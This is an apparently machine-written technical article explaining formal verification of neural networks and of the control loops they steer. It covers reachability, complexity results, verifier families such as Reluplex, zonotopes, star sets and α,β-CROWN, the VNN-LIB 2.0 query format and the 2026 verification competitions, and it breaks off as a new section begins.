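# Formal verification of neural networks and hybrid systems: component-level and system-level approaches

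## What does it mean to verify a neural network or the system it controls?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Researchers developed it for software and digital circuits, where a model checker can explore every possible execution of a program's model and either confirm the specification or return an execution that violates it. Over the past decade, researchers have extended formal verification to neural networks and to the cars, drones and aircraft that neural networks may steer.

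*Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, a survey by Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), divides verification work into two main streams. Component-level (or open-loop) verification proves properties of the network alone, while system-level (or closed-loop) verification proves properties of the whole system's behaviour over time.

### The network and the loop around it

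A feedforward neural network takes a list of numbers and computes another list, layer by layer. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. Much of the verification literature assumes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps a sum $z$ to $\max(0,z)$, so negative sums become zero and others stay the same. Training sets the weights, and verification starts after training ends.

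*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. On the input (1, 2), the first hidden unit computes $-1\cdot 1+4\cdot 2+5=12$ and passes on 12. The second computes $3\cdot 1-8\cdot 2+6=-7$ and passes on 0. The output is then $-0.5\cdot 12+1\cdot 0+2=-4$. For every nearby input, the first unit stays active and the second stays at zero, so the network computes $0.5x_1-2x_2-0.5$. Each pattern of active and inactive units has its own linear formula, valid on its own region of inputs. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and most of the difficulty of verifying one comes from the number of pieces.

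The plant is the physical process under control. Its state $s(t)$, say a set of positions and speeds, follows a differential equation $s'(t)=f(t,s(t),u(t))$, where $u(t)$ is the command from the controller. Every $T$ seconds, the control period, a digital controller samples the state, runs the network and issues a command, which then stays constant for a full period. In the model of Clavière and colleagues, a new command takes effect one period after the sample, because a real controller needs time to compute. Plant and controller form a closed loop because each command changes the state, which determines the next command. The loop is a hybrid system, meaning that it changes both continuously, as the plant moves, and in jumps, as the command switches.

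A benchmark on adaptive cruise control shows all of these parts. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, set it out among the 12 problems of a yearly friendly competition between closed-loop verification tools. A car with a network for a controller (the "ego" car) follows a lead car, and each car obeys

$$x'=v,\qquad v'=a,\qquad a'=-2a+2a_c-0.0001\,v^2,$$

where $x$, $v$ and $a$ are position, speed and acceleration, $a_c$ is the commanded acceleration and the last term is air drag. The real acceleration therefore trails the commanded one by about half a second. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 s it receives the set speed of 30, the desired time gap of 1.4 s, the ego car's speed, the distance $D_{rel}$ to the lead car and the relative speed, and it returns the ego car's commanded acceleration.

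At the start the lead car is somewhere between positions 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2. The ego car is between 10 and 11, with a speed between 30 and 30.2, and neither car is accelerating. Then the lead car brakes with a constant command of −2. For the next 5 s the ego car must keep

$$D_{rel}\ \ge\ D_{safe}=10+1.4\,v_{ego}.$$

The initial distance is at least 79 and the required distance is at most about 52. If the ego car held its speed, the distance after 5 s would still be about 67 in the worst case, so the scenario doesn't require clever driving. A proof has to show that the network never does something strange, such as accelerating hard towards the car ahead, at any of its 50 decisions and from any of the infinitely many starting states.

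### Two problem statements

Write $N$ for the function that the network computes, $X$ for a set of inputs and $Y$ for a set of acceptable outputs. The component-level problem is to decide whether

$$\text{for every } x\in X:\quad N(x)\in Y.$$

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) note in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that typically $X$ is a box or a ball and $Y$ is a set of linear inequalities. For the cruise controller, one might ask whether the commanded acceleration is negative whenever the distance is between 50 and 55 and the lead car is at least 5 slower.

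For the system-level problem, let $I$ be the set of initial states, $\tau$ the time horizon and $E$ the set of unsafe states. The problem is to decide whether

$$\text{for every } s(0)\in I \text{ and every } t\in[0,\tau]:\quad s(t)\notin E.$$

In the benchmark, $I$ comes from the intervals above, $\tau$ is 5 s, and $E$ contains every state with $D_{rel}<10+1.4\,v_{ego}$. The component-level statement constrains the network's outputs and does not involve time, whereas the system-level statement constrains the plant's states and depends on the network only through its effect on $s(t)$.

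Some closed-loop specifications require the system to reach a goal rather than only avoid danger. Another problem in the same competition requires a small wheeled vehicle to arrive in a target region within 10 s. Temporal logics can express more complex requirements by adding operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use in robotics. In signal temporal logic, the cruise control requirement is $\Box_{[0,5]}(D_{rel}-1.4\,v_{ego}\ge 10)$, where $\Box_{[0,5]}$ means "at all times from 0 to 5".

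### Testing, falsification and proof

A test runs the closed loop from one initial state. Since $I$ contains infinitely many, passing any finite number of tests does not prove the system safe. Falsification is testing that deliberately searches for a behaviour that violates the specification. Finding one proves the system unsafe, but a failed search does not prove it safe, since there may be a violation among the behaviours it did not cover.

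Even a violation found in simulation needs checking, because a simulator solves the differential equations only approximately. Sasaki and colleagues report that the developers of CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulate random runs. If a run violates the specification, they recompute it with guaranteed error bounds before counting it as a violation. If no run does, they attempt a proof.

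The proof has to cover all the initial states, so it works with sets of states instead of single runs. The reachable set $R_{[0,\tau]}$ contains every state that the system can enter from $I$ within time $\tau$, and the system is safe exactly when $R_{[0,\tau]}$ and $E$ have no state in common. Tools can rarely compute the reachable set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation $\tilde R$, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If $\tilde R$ contains no state in $E$, then neither does the true reachable set, and the system is safe.

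If $\tilde R$ overlaps $E$, some real trajectory may enter the unsafe set, or the overlap may consist entirely of surplus states that the system never visits. The computation cannot distinguish these cases, so the right answer is "unknown", and the failed proof of safety is not evidence of a crash.

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound, so the difficulty is in making $\tilde R$ tight enough to prove something. A method can also easily become unsound by accident. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance controller because it checked the reachable states only at separate instants, and not in between.

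### Boxes and zonotopes

A computer needs a finite description of an infinite set, and the simplest is a box, which consists of one interval for each coordinate. The initial set of the cruise control benchmark is a box with six intervals, two of which (the accelerations) have zero width. A box in $n$ dimensions takes $2n$ numbers to store, but it can't represent how the coordinates depend on one another.

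Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1,1]$ and that a layer computes $y_1=x_1+x_2$ and $y_2=x_1-x_2$. The possible outputs fill a diamond with corners at $(\pm 2,0)$ and $(0,\pm 2)$. The smallest axis-aligned box around that diamond is the square $[-2,2]\times[-2,2]$, which has twice the area. If the specification requires $y_1+y_2<3$, every output satisfies it, since $y_1+y_2=2x_1$ is at most 2. But the square also contains the point $(2,2)$, where the sum is 4, so a proof that uses the square fails.

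A zonotope is a centrally symmetric convex set written as a centre $c$ plus a weighted sum of vectors $g_1,\dots,g_p$, its generators:

$$Z=\Big\{\,c+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\alpha_i g_i \ :\ -1\le\alpha_i\le 1\,\Big\}.$$

The diamond is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1). This description gives 2 as the largest value of $y_1+y_2$, so the proof succeeds. Zonotopes suit neural networks because the linear part of a layer maps one zonotope exactly onto another. The new centre is the old one multiplied by the weight matrix plus the bias, and the new generators are the old ones multiplied by the weight matrix. ReLU then folds the set along the coordinate axes. The result is generally no longer a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose it in a new one that includes some extra points.

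In a closed loop, that surplus carries over from one control period to the next, because the enclosure at the end of each period is the starting set for the following one. Clavière and colleagues found that a single box was too loose even for the motion within one period, so they divided each period into several shorter integration steps and used a box for each.

### What theory rules out

For ReLU networks, an algorithm can in principle always give an exact answer without this approximation, but it can be slow. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that deciding whether some input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities leads to an output that satisfies another is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Katz and colleagues had published the claim earlier, but their proof had flaws. For example, a small sub-network meant to accept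 only inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepted everything in between.

The repaired argument is short enough to sketch. Take a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables, made of clauses that each join three variables or their negations by "or". Deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true is the standard hard problem 3-SAT. Give the network one input $x_i\in[0,1]$ per variable and a single hidden layer, so that its output is

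$$\sum_i\big|x_i-\tfrac12\big|\;-\;\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\ell_{j1}-\ell_{j2}-\ell_{j3}\big),$$

where each $\ell$ is an input $x_i$ or its negation $1-x_i$, and where two ReLU units produce each absolute value. The first sum reaches $n/2$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is zero only if every clause then contains something true. So the output can equal $n/2$ precisely when the formula has a solution, and a fast verifier would be a fast solver for 3-SAT. One hidden layer and one output are enough for this, and Sälzer and Lange show that a network whose weights and biases take only three distinct values can be just as hard.

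The other half of their result explains how exact tools can work. Once we guess which ReLU units are active, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming can check the rest quickly. A network with 100 ReLU units has up to $2^{100}$ activation patterns, about $10^{30}$, although many may match no input.

Verification concerns all inputs, whereas Sälzer and Lange study whether some input satisfies a property, so the two problems are complementary. A counterexample to verification is easy to check, but no short certificate is known for the absence of one. Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove that verification is coNP-hard even with two layers and one output, for any input set $X$ with an interior, so simplifying $X$ does not help. Reducing the number of input dimensions helps only to a limited extent. For basic questions such as whether the output is ever positive, plain enumeration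 takes time with an exponent of $(\ell-1)d$ for $\ell$ layers and $d$ input dimensions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this is essentially optimal under a standard conjecture about 3-SAT. With five layers and five input dimensions, the exponent is 20. These are all worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be far easier to verify.

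Hybrid systems pose a different obstacle because reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case, however long it runs. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) examined where decidability ends for hybrid automata, which are models that switch between a finite number of modes, each with its own law of motion. Reachability is decidable if, in each mode, every variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval (a water tank that drains at 2 to 4 cm per second, for instance) and gets a new value whenever a switch changes that interval. It is undecidable for systems with a set of clocks and a single stopwatch, because they can simulate a general computer, and deciding reachability would then require solving the halting problem.

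Clavière and colleagues point out that closed-loop safety is undecidable for nonlinear plants whatever the controller, so replacing the network with something simpler would not make the problem decidable. The cruise control plant is nonlinear because of its drag term, but undecidability is a property of the whole class of problems, and any one of them may still have an easy proof.

Limiting the time horizon does not restore decidability either. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, make the time-bounded problem decidable for a wide range of nonlinear systems by changing the permitted answers. Their algorithm returns either "safe", which is exact, or "δ-unsafe", which means that the system would violate the specification under some perturbation of size at most δ. This seems a small concession, since every physical machine is subject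 to slight disturbances, and a design that a tiny disturbance can make unsafe is a bad design anyway. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives a proof method that is complete for robust reachability properties even over unbounded time.

Tool builders must approximate, restrict the class of problems, or accept long running times. A tool that verifies a network alone can be both sound and complete if its user is willing to wait. For closed-loop systems with a nonlinear plant, most tools guarantee only soundness and search for any $\tilde R$ that contains the reachable set and does not intersect $E$. CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools in the 2026 competition, splits the state space into smaller parts to tighten its enclosure and includes a separate falsifier that searches for real violations by sampling.

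## How do tools prove properties of a neural network on its own?

A tool that verifies a network alone takes the network, a set $X$ of inputs, and a description of the outputs that would violate the specification. It searches for an input in $X$ that leads to such an output. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for all of $X$. Tools report a violation as "sat", because the conditions for a violation are satisfiable, and a proof that the property holds as "unsat".

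### Robustness and input-output rules

Local robustness is the standard property for classifiers. Suppose a network computes one score $N_j$ per class and gives class $c$ the highest score on an image $x_0$. It is locally robust at $x_0$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \max_i|x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon:\quad N_c(x)>N_j(x)\ \text{ for all } j\ne c.$$

The inputs form a box, and each difference $N_c-N_j$ is a linear function of the outputs, so the tool must show that the smallest value of each difference over this box is positive. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark with 3,072 values per image and $\varepsilon=1/255$, or one brightness level per colour channel. A proof of robustness shows that small changes to $x_0$ do not alter the network's answer.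 It does not show that the answer is correct or that the network is robust around other images.

Input-output rules come from knowledge of the task rather than from a single example. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks to the competition. They estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings, and some of their rules require the estimate to be in an expected range when the readings are in certain ranges. Another benchmark joins two networks, one that draws a camera image of a car at a requested distance and one that estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance.

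### Two small networks

Whichever property it checks, a tool usually begins by finding bounds $l\le z\le u$ on the sum $z$ that enters each ReLU unit, valid for every input in $X$. If $l\ge 0$, the unit is active and passes $z$ on unchanged. If $u\le 0$, its output is always zero. In both cases the unit is linear over $X$. Unstable units, those with $l<0<u$, are harder to handle because the bounds don't establish that they are linear.

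Two tiny networks show how the methods differ. Let $x$ range over $[-1,1]$ and take

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad w=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x.$$

Both compute $|x|$, so the true range of each is $[0,1]$. Suppose we want to prove that $y\le 1$ and $w\ge 0$.

Plain interval arithmetic puts each ReLU output in $[0,1]$, which gives $y\le 2$. But $y$ could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second at the same time. For $w$, the intervals give $2\cdot[0,1]-[-1,1]=[-1,3]$. Both bounds are sound but too loose to prove the properties we want.

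### SMT solving with lazy case splits

The most direct exact method tries every activation pattern, which can require solving $2^n$ linear problems for $n$ units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays deciding which units are active for as long as possible. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for a branch of mathematics, in this case linear arithmetic.

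Reluplex extends the simplex method, which solves systems of linear inequalities by keeping a trial value for every variable and repairing any value that breaks a constraint. It represents each ReLU with two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and allows their trial values to temporarily violate the ReLU function.

The equations in Katz and colleagues' running example encode the same function as $y$. Write $p=x$ and $q=-x$ for the two sums and $p'$ and $q'$ for the two outputs, so that $y=p'+q'$. The query asks for an $x$ in $[0,1]$ with $y$ in $[0.5,1]$:

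1. All values start at 0. Since $y$ is too small, the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. The equation $y=p'+q'$ now fails, so the algorithm raises $p'$ to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now fails, because $p'=0.5$ while $\max(0,p)=0$. The algorithm raises $p$ to 0.5.
4. The equations $p=x$ and $q=-x$ then require $x=0.5$ and $q=-0.5$. The second ReLU gives $\max(0,-0.5)=0=q'$, so every constraint holds.

The answer is "sat" with $x=0.5$, and the algorithm never had to decide whether a unit was active.

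An impossible query usually requires splitting. One example is the query for an $x$ in $[-1,1]$ with $y\ge 1.5$. No series of repairs can succeed, so the algorithm eventually splits on the first unit. If the first unit is active, then $x\ge 0$, which makes the second unit inactive, and $y=x\le 1$. If the first unit is inactive, then $x\le 0$ and $y=-x\le 1$. Both cases contradict $y\ge 1.5$, so the answer is "unsat". Splitting on the first unit was enough because the new bound on $x$ also determined the state of the second.

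Katz and colleagues saw this happen on a larger scale in networks with 300 ReLU units. After their program split on about 10% of the units, the tighter bounds often fixed all the others as active or inactive. The program splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. When a branch fails, the program works out which earlier choice caused the contradiction and returns straight to it, undoing any later choices.

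Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and four existing general-purpose SMT solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. Two of the other solvers solved two queries each, and the remaining two solved none.

Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, and its running time depends mainly on how many splits it needs. The implementation uses floating-point numbers because exact fractions are at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors mean the implementation is not guaranteed to be sound.

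Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a rewrite from scratch, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). It still combines linear programming with case splits. One version can also produce a proof tree that shows why a query is unsatisfiable. The tree's size depends on the number of splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can be exponential in the number of neurons. Marabou was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition.

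NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, did compete. It uses another technique from SMT solvers, conflict-driven clause learning. For example, if the tool finds that unit 3 cannot be active while unit 8 is inactive, it records this as a conflict clause and skips every later branch that contains the combination. To check whether a branch is still possible, it uses over-approximations of the network, which take less computation than exact reasoning.

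Tools can also reuse conflict clauses from one query in the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) explains that this is safe if both queries concern the same network and the second only narrows the permitted inputs and outputs. For example, a clause learned while testing an image at radius 0.02 remains valid at radius 0.01. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) suggests extracting such clauses from Marabou's proofs, which no verifier did at the time, to its authors' knowledge.

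### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One such variable per unstable unit is enough to encode a ReLU network exactly. For a unit with sum $z$, bounds $l<0<u$ and output $v$, add a switch $\delta\in\{0,1\}$ and require

$$v\ge 0,\qquad v\ge z,\qquad v\le u\,\delta,\qquad v\le z-l\,(1-\delta).$$

If $\delta=1$, the second and fourth constraints force $v=z$. If $\delta=0$, the first and third force $v=0$. A general solver such as Gurobi can then minimise an output or search for a violation of the property. Apart from rounding errors, the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

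Solvers make progress by first relaxing the problem, here by letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating $\delta$ leaves three inequalities:

$$v\ge 0,\qquad v\ge z,\qquad v\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

This is the triangle relaxation. Its corners are $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, and the true ReLU runs along the two lower sides. The error is largest at $z=0$, where $v$ should be 0 but the triangle allows anything up to $-ul/(u-l)$. That limit is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1, and 0.05 for bounds of −0.1 and 0.1. So how hard a mixed-integer program is to solve depends on how many units are unstable and how tight $l$ and $u$ are.

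The triangle gives the exact upper bound for our first network. Its upper side is $(x+1)/2$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $(1-x)/2$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. These add up to 1 for every $x$, so $y\le 1$. Intervals gave 2 because they replace each unit by a pair of numbers, whereas the lines still depend on $x$, so one falls as the other rises.

Relaxation alone is often not enough to decide a query, and then the solver has to branch on the switches. In the eight-query test, Gurobi answered three queries within about a second each and timed out on the other five. Katz and colleagues found from its logs that the timeouts were the queries where it couldn't avoid case splits. That test used a 2017 encoding, and the method is now mostly used inside other tools. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, uses it for smaller networks after computing tight values of $l$ and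 $u$ by other means. Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, can pass individual subproblems to a mixed-integer solver.

### Abstract interpretation with boxes, zonotopes and star sets

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, runs the network on a set of inputs rather than a single input. For each layer, the tool computes a set containing every value the layer can produce. This set is usually an over-approximation, so a single pass is sound but incomplete.

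With boxes, the method is interval arithmetic. It takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it loses all dependence between units, as the bound $y\le 2$ showed.

Zonotopes keep much of that dependence and lose precision only at unstable ReLUs, which need an enclosure. A common choice is a band between two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$, which adds one new generator to the zonotope. For bounds of −1 and 1, the band is

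$$\tfrac12 z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \tfrac12 z+\tfrac12.$$

In $y$, the terms $x/2$ and $-x/2$ cancel and leave the exact range $[0,1]$. The same happens in $w$, because $2\cdot x/2-x=0$. For most networks the computed range is not exact, since the band has twice the area of the triangle. However, zonotopes need only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. The amount of computation grows with the number of generators, and so with the number of unstable units.

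PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, entered the competition in 2026, while ERAN, an older tool of this family, did not. PyRAT uses several kinds of zonotope. Because a single pass is incomplete, it splits on the inputs for small networks and on the ReLU units for larger ones. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), its developers describe it as sound and, for ReLU networks, complete given enough time. CORA also propagates zonotopes on a GPU. It encloses the unsafe inputs more and more tightly and concentrates its search there.

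Star sets are more flexible. A star set consists of a centre $c$, vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ and linear constraints on their weights:

$$\Theta=\Big\{\,c+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i v_i\ :\ C\lambda\le d\,\Big\}.$$

If the only constraints are that each $\lambda_i$ lies between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. With more rows in the matrix $C$ and the vector $d$, it can represent any bounded convex set with flat sides. A linear layer changes $c$ and the $v_i$ but not the constraints.

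A tool can handle an unstable ReLU exactly or approximately. The exact method splits the star in two. One part gets the constraint $z\ge 0$ and is otherwise unchanged. The other gets $z\le 0$, and the tool sets the unit's output to zero there. For our first network this gives one star with $x$ in $[0,1]$, where $y=x$, and another with $x$ in $[-1,0]$, where $y=-x$. Together they give the exact range of $y$. This method is sound and complete, but each unstable unit can double the number of stars. The approximate method keeps one star, adds a new weight for the unit's output and constrains it by the triangle relaxation. It is sound but incomplete, and most of the computation goes into solving linear programs to find $l$ and $u$ for each unit.

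The exact method can also find every input that violates the property. The same weights $\lambda$ describe an input and the output it produces, so intersecting the output star with the set of violating outputs identifies the inputs that produce them. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can construct this complete set of counterexamples. For each query it first samples inputs in search of a violation. It then tries a rough star-set approximation, a finer one and finally, where possible, the exact method, stopping as soon as one succeeds. Its statistical mode for larger networks provides only a probabilistic guarantee. In 2026 the same group entered n2v, a successor in Python. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, also builds on star sets and switches between several levels of approximation while remaining complete.

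### Linear bound propagation

The highest-ranked tools mostly use a simpler object than a star. For each output, they compute a single linear function of the input that lies below that output everywhere in the box. CROWN introduced this method, and α,β-CROWN, led from the University of Illinois, developed from it through a series of extensions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the method step by step.

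The calculation runs backwards from the output. Suppose $F=\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$ and we want a lower bound. The tool replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line, which must lie below the ReLU if $c_i$ is positive and above it if $c_i$ is negative. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can be any $\alpha_i z_i$ with $0\le\alpha_i\le 1$, because then $\alpha_i z_i\le\max(0,z_i)$ for every $z_i$.

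Now $F$ has a lower bound that is linear in the $z_i$. Each $z_i$ is itself a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so the tool substitutes that function and repeats the procedure one layer further back. When it reaches the input, it has

$$F(x)\ \ge\ a^{\top}x+b\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

The minimum of the right-hand side is at a corner of the box, and the signs of the entries of $a$ determine which corner. If the minimum is positive, the tool has proved $F>0$.

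One such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, the basic step in training a network. The tool needs $l$ and $u$ for every unit before it can draw the lines, and it gets the tightest values by running the same procedure with each unit in turn as the output. The method can handle any operation that fits between two linear functions, so α,β-CROWN also supports sines, products and divisions.

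For the second network, the coefficient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 2, so the tool uses the lower line $\alpha x$:

$$w\ \ge\ 2\alpha x-x=(2\alpha-1)\,x\ \ge\ -|2\alpha-1|.$$

With $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$, the bound is −1, which is no better than the interval bound. With $\alpha=0.5$, it is 0, which is exact. The triangle has two lower sides, $v\ge 0$ and $v\ge z$, but the backward pass can use only one lower line per unit, so the bound depends on that line's slope, $\alpha$.

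CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the proved lower bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any point, and poorly chosen slopes only make the bound looser. $w$ has a single slope to optimise, but a large network can have thousands, and the best value for one depends on the others.

### Branch and bound

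Another way to prove $w\ge 0$ is to split the input at $x=0$. On $[0,1]$ the unit is active and $w=x\ge 0$. On $[-1,0]$ it is inactive and $w=-x\ge 0$. Neither half contains an unstable unit, so the proof needs no relaxation.

Since the right slope already proved the same bound, that example does not yet show why anyone would branch. Consider

$$d=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

with two separate units, as happens when one compares a network with a copy of itself. The true value is always 0. The first unit gets the lower line $\alpha x$ and the second, because of its minus sign, the upper line $(x+1)/2$. The resulting bound is

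$$d\ \ge\ \big(\alpha-\tfrac12\big)x-\tfrac12\ \ge\ -\tfrac12-\big|\alpha-\tfrac12\big|,$$

and even the best slope gives only −0.5. The triangle relaxation treats the two units as unrelated, and no value of $\alpha$ changes that. After a split at $x=0$, both units are linear on each half and the bound is exactly 0.

A branch-and-bound tool computes a bound for the whole box, splits the box if the bound is inconclusive, and discards every part for which it can prove the property. It repeats this on the remaining parts as often as necessary. α,β-CROWN can simply halve the widest side of the box, but according to Li and colleagues, it more often halves the side with the largest $|a_i|(u_i-l_i)$, which corresponds to the input whose variation lowers the bound most. Here $a_i$ is the coefficient of input $i$ in the linear bound, and $[l_i,u_i]$ is the input's range.

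Splitting the input box works well when there are few inputs. Halving each side once gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but $2^{3072}$ for a small colour image. For image networks, tools instead split on unstable units, treating the cases $z\ge 0$ and $z\le 0$ separately. But in a deep network, the condition $z\ge 0$ cuts through the box at an angle or along a bent surface, so the remaining part is no longer a box.

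β-CROWN builds the condition into the bound instead. On the branch where $z\ge 0$, subtracting $\beta z$ from $F$ can only lower it if $\beta\ge 0$. So any lower bound for $F-\beta z$ over the whole box is also a lower bound for $F$ on that branch. The tool then optimises $\beta$ together with the slopes. In our second network, the branch $x\ge 0$ has $w=x$, whose minimum over the full box $[-1,1]$ is −1. With $\beta=1$ the expression becomes $x-x=0$, and the bound rises to 0. The other branch works in the same way, so β-CROWN proves $w\ge 0$ without ever cutting up the box.

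α,β-CROWN first runs an attack, which searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points. If the attack fails, it computes bounds. If the bounds are inconclusive, it branches, handling tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. It can also tighten the bounds with cutting planes, which are additional linear constraints that can link several units. If time runs out, the result is "unknown".

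When it splits on units, the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, because a branch with no unstable units left is a linear problem. No finite number of splits makes a sine or a product linear, but smaller boxes give tighter bounds, so the tool will eventually prove any property that holds with some margin. In all cases, the amount of computation depends on the number of subproblems, which each further split can double.

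The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes. Its organisers included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never branches. In the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and proved 1,982. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and α,β-CROWN has other refinements too. But most of the difference is in the proofs, where one would expect branching to matter.

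The four families now overlap. PyRAT and CORA combine zonotopes with branching, and nnenum has added CROWN-style linear bounds. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, includes zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes, and branch and bound.

### Comparing several runs of a network

Some properties concern two inputs at once, or two networks, so no single run can violate them. Logicians call them hyperproperties. Three kinds are common in verification:

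- Monotonicity: if $x\le x'$, then $N(x)\le N(x')$. A system that predicts how many records a database query will return should not predict fewer for a broader query.
- Global robustness: if any two inputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$, their outputs differ by at most some $\eta$. Unlike local robustness, this is not tied to one chosen image.
- Equivalence: $|N(x)-N'(x)|\le\eta$ for all $x$ in $X$, where $N'$ is a retrained or compressed version of $N$.

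VNN-LIB is the standard format for writing queries for different verifiers, and the network itself is stored in a separate ONNX file. Until recently, VNN-LIB could not directly express properties involving more than one network, input or output, because version 1.0 allowed only one of each. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises this limit and the version's lack of a formally defined syntax and meaning.

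Users worked around the limits by changing the network. They merged two networks into a single file to compare them. To relate a controller's output to its input, the designers of one benchmark added a connection that copies the input to the output. A benchmark for power grids has sines and cosines built into the network because the format cannot express them. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the file the tool verifies is then no longer the one that runs in practice. Merging networks also prevents a verifier from reusing bounds between them.

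Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks, or the same one several times. Leaving out the line for the version number, a query about the monotonicity of a network with one input and one output reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
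(assert (<= V[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The query describes a violation of monotonicity, in which two inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the first input is no larger than the second, but the first output is larger. An answer of "unsat" proves that the network is monotone on that interval. For $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ the answer is "sat", for example with inputs −1 and 0 and outputs 1 and 0.

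The line `(equal-to f)` means that both declarations refer to the same file. For a retrained or compressed network, users can instead write `isomorphic-to`, which means the networks have the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues expect this information to make verifiers much faster by letting them transfer bounds from one copy to the other. Queries can also refer to values inside a network, such as the code that an encoder passes to a decoder.

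Uptake of the new format was quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version in it. The extended track had 50 monotonicity queries and 50 queries on pairs of isomorphic networks that existed only in version 2.0. PyRAT's developers added support for such queries, using the tool's zonotopes to capture the relations between inputs and networks.

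The word `real` in the example permits the verifier to assume exact arithmetic. Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, but many verifiers analyse them as if they computed with exact real numbers, so a proof may not hold for the program that runs. Version 1.0 did not specify which arithmetic a query referred to. In version 2.0, a user who writes `float32` asks about the network as it runs, with 32-bit numbers, while a user who writes `real` accepts that rounding may invalidate the result.

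## How large a network can today's tools verify, and can their answers be trusted?

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition between network verifiers, provides the best public evidence on both questions. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,618 queries, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track had 24 benchmarks (sets of related queries) with 3,373 queries in total, and the extended track had six benchmarks with 245 queries. The entrants vote on which benchmarks go into the regular track.

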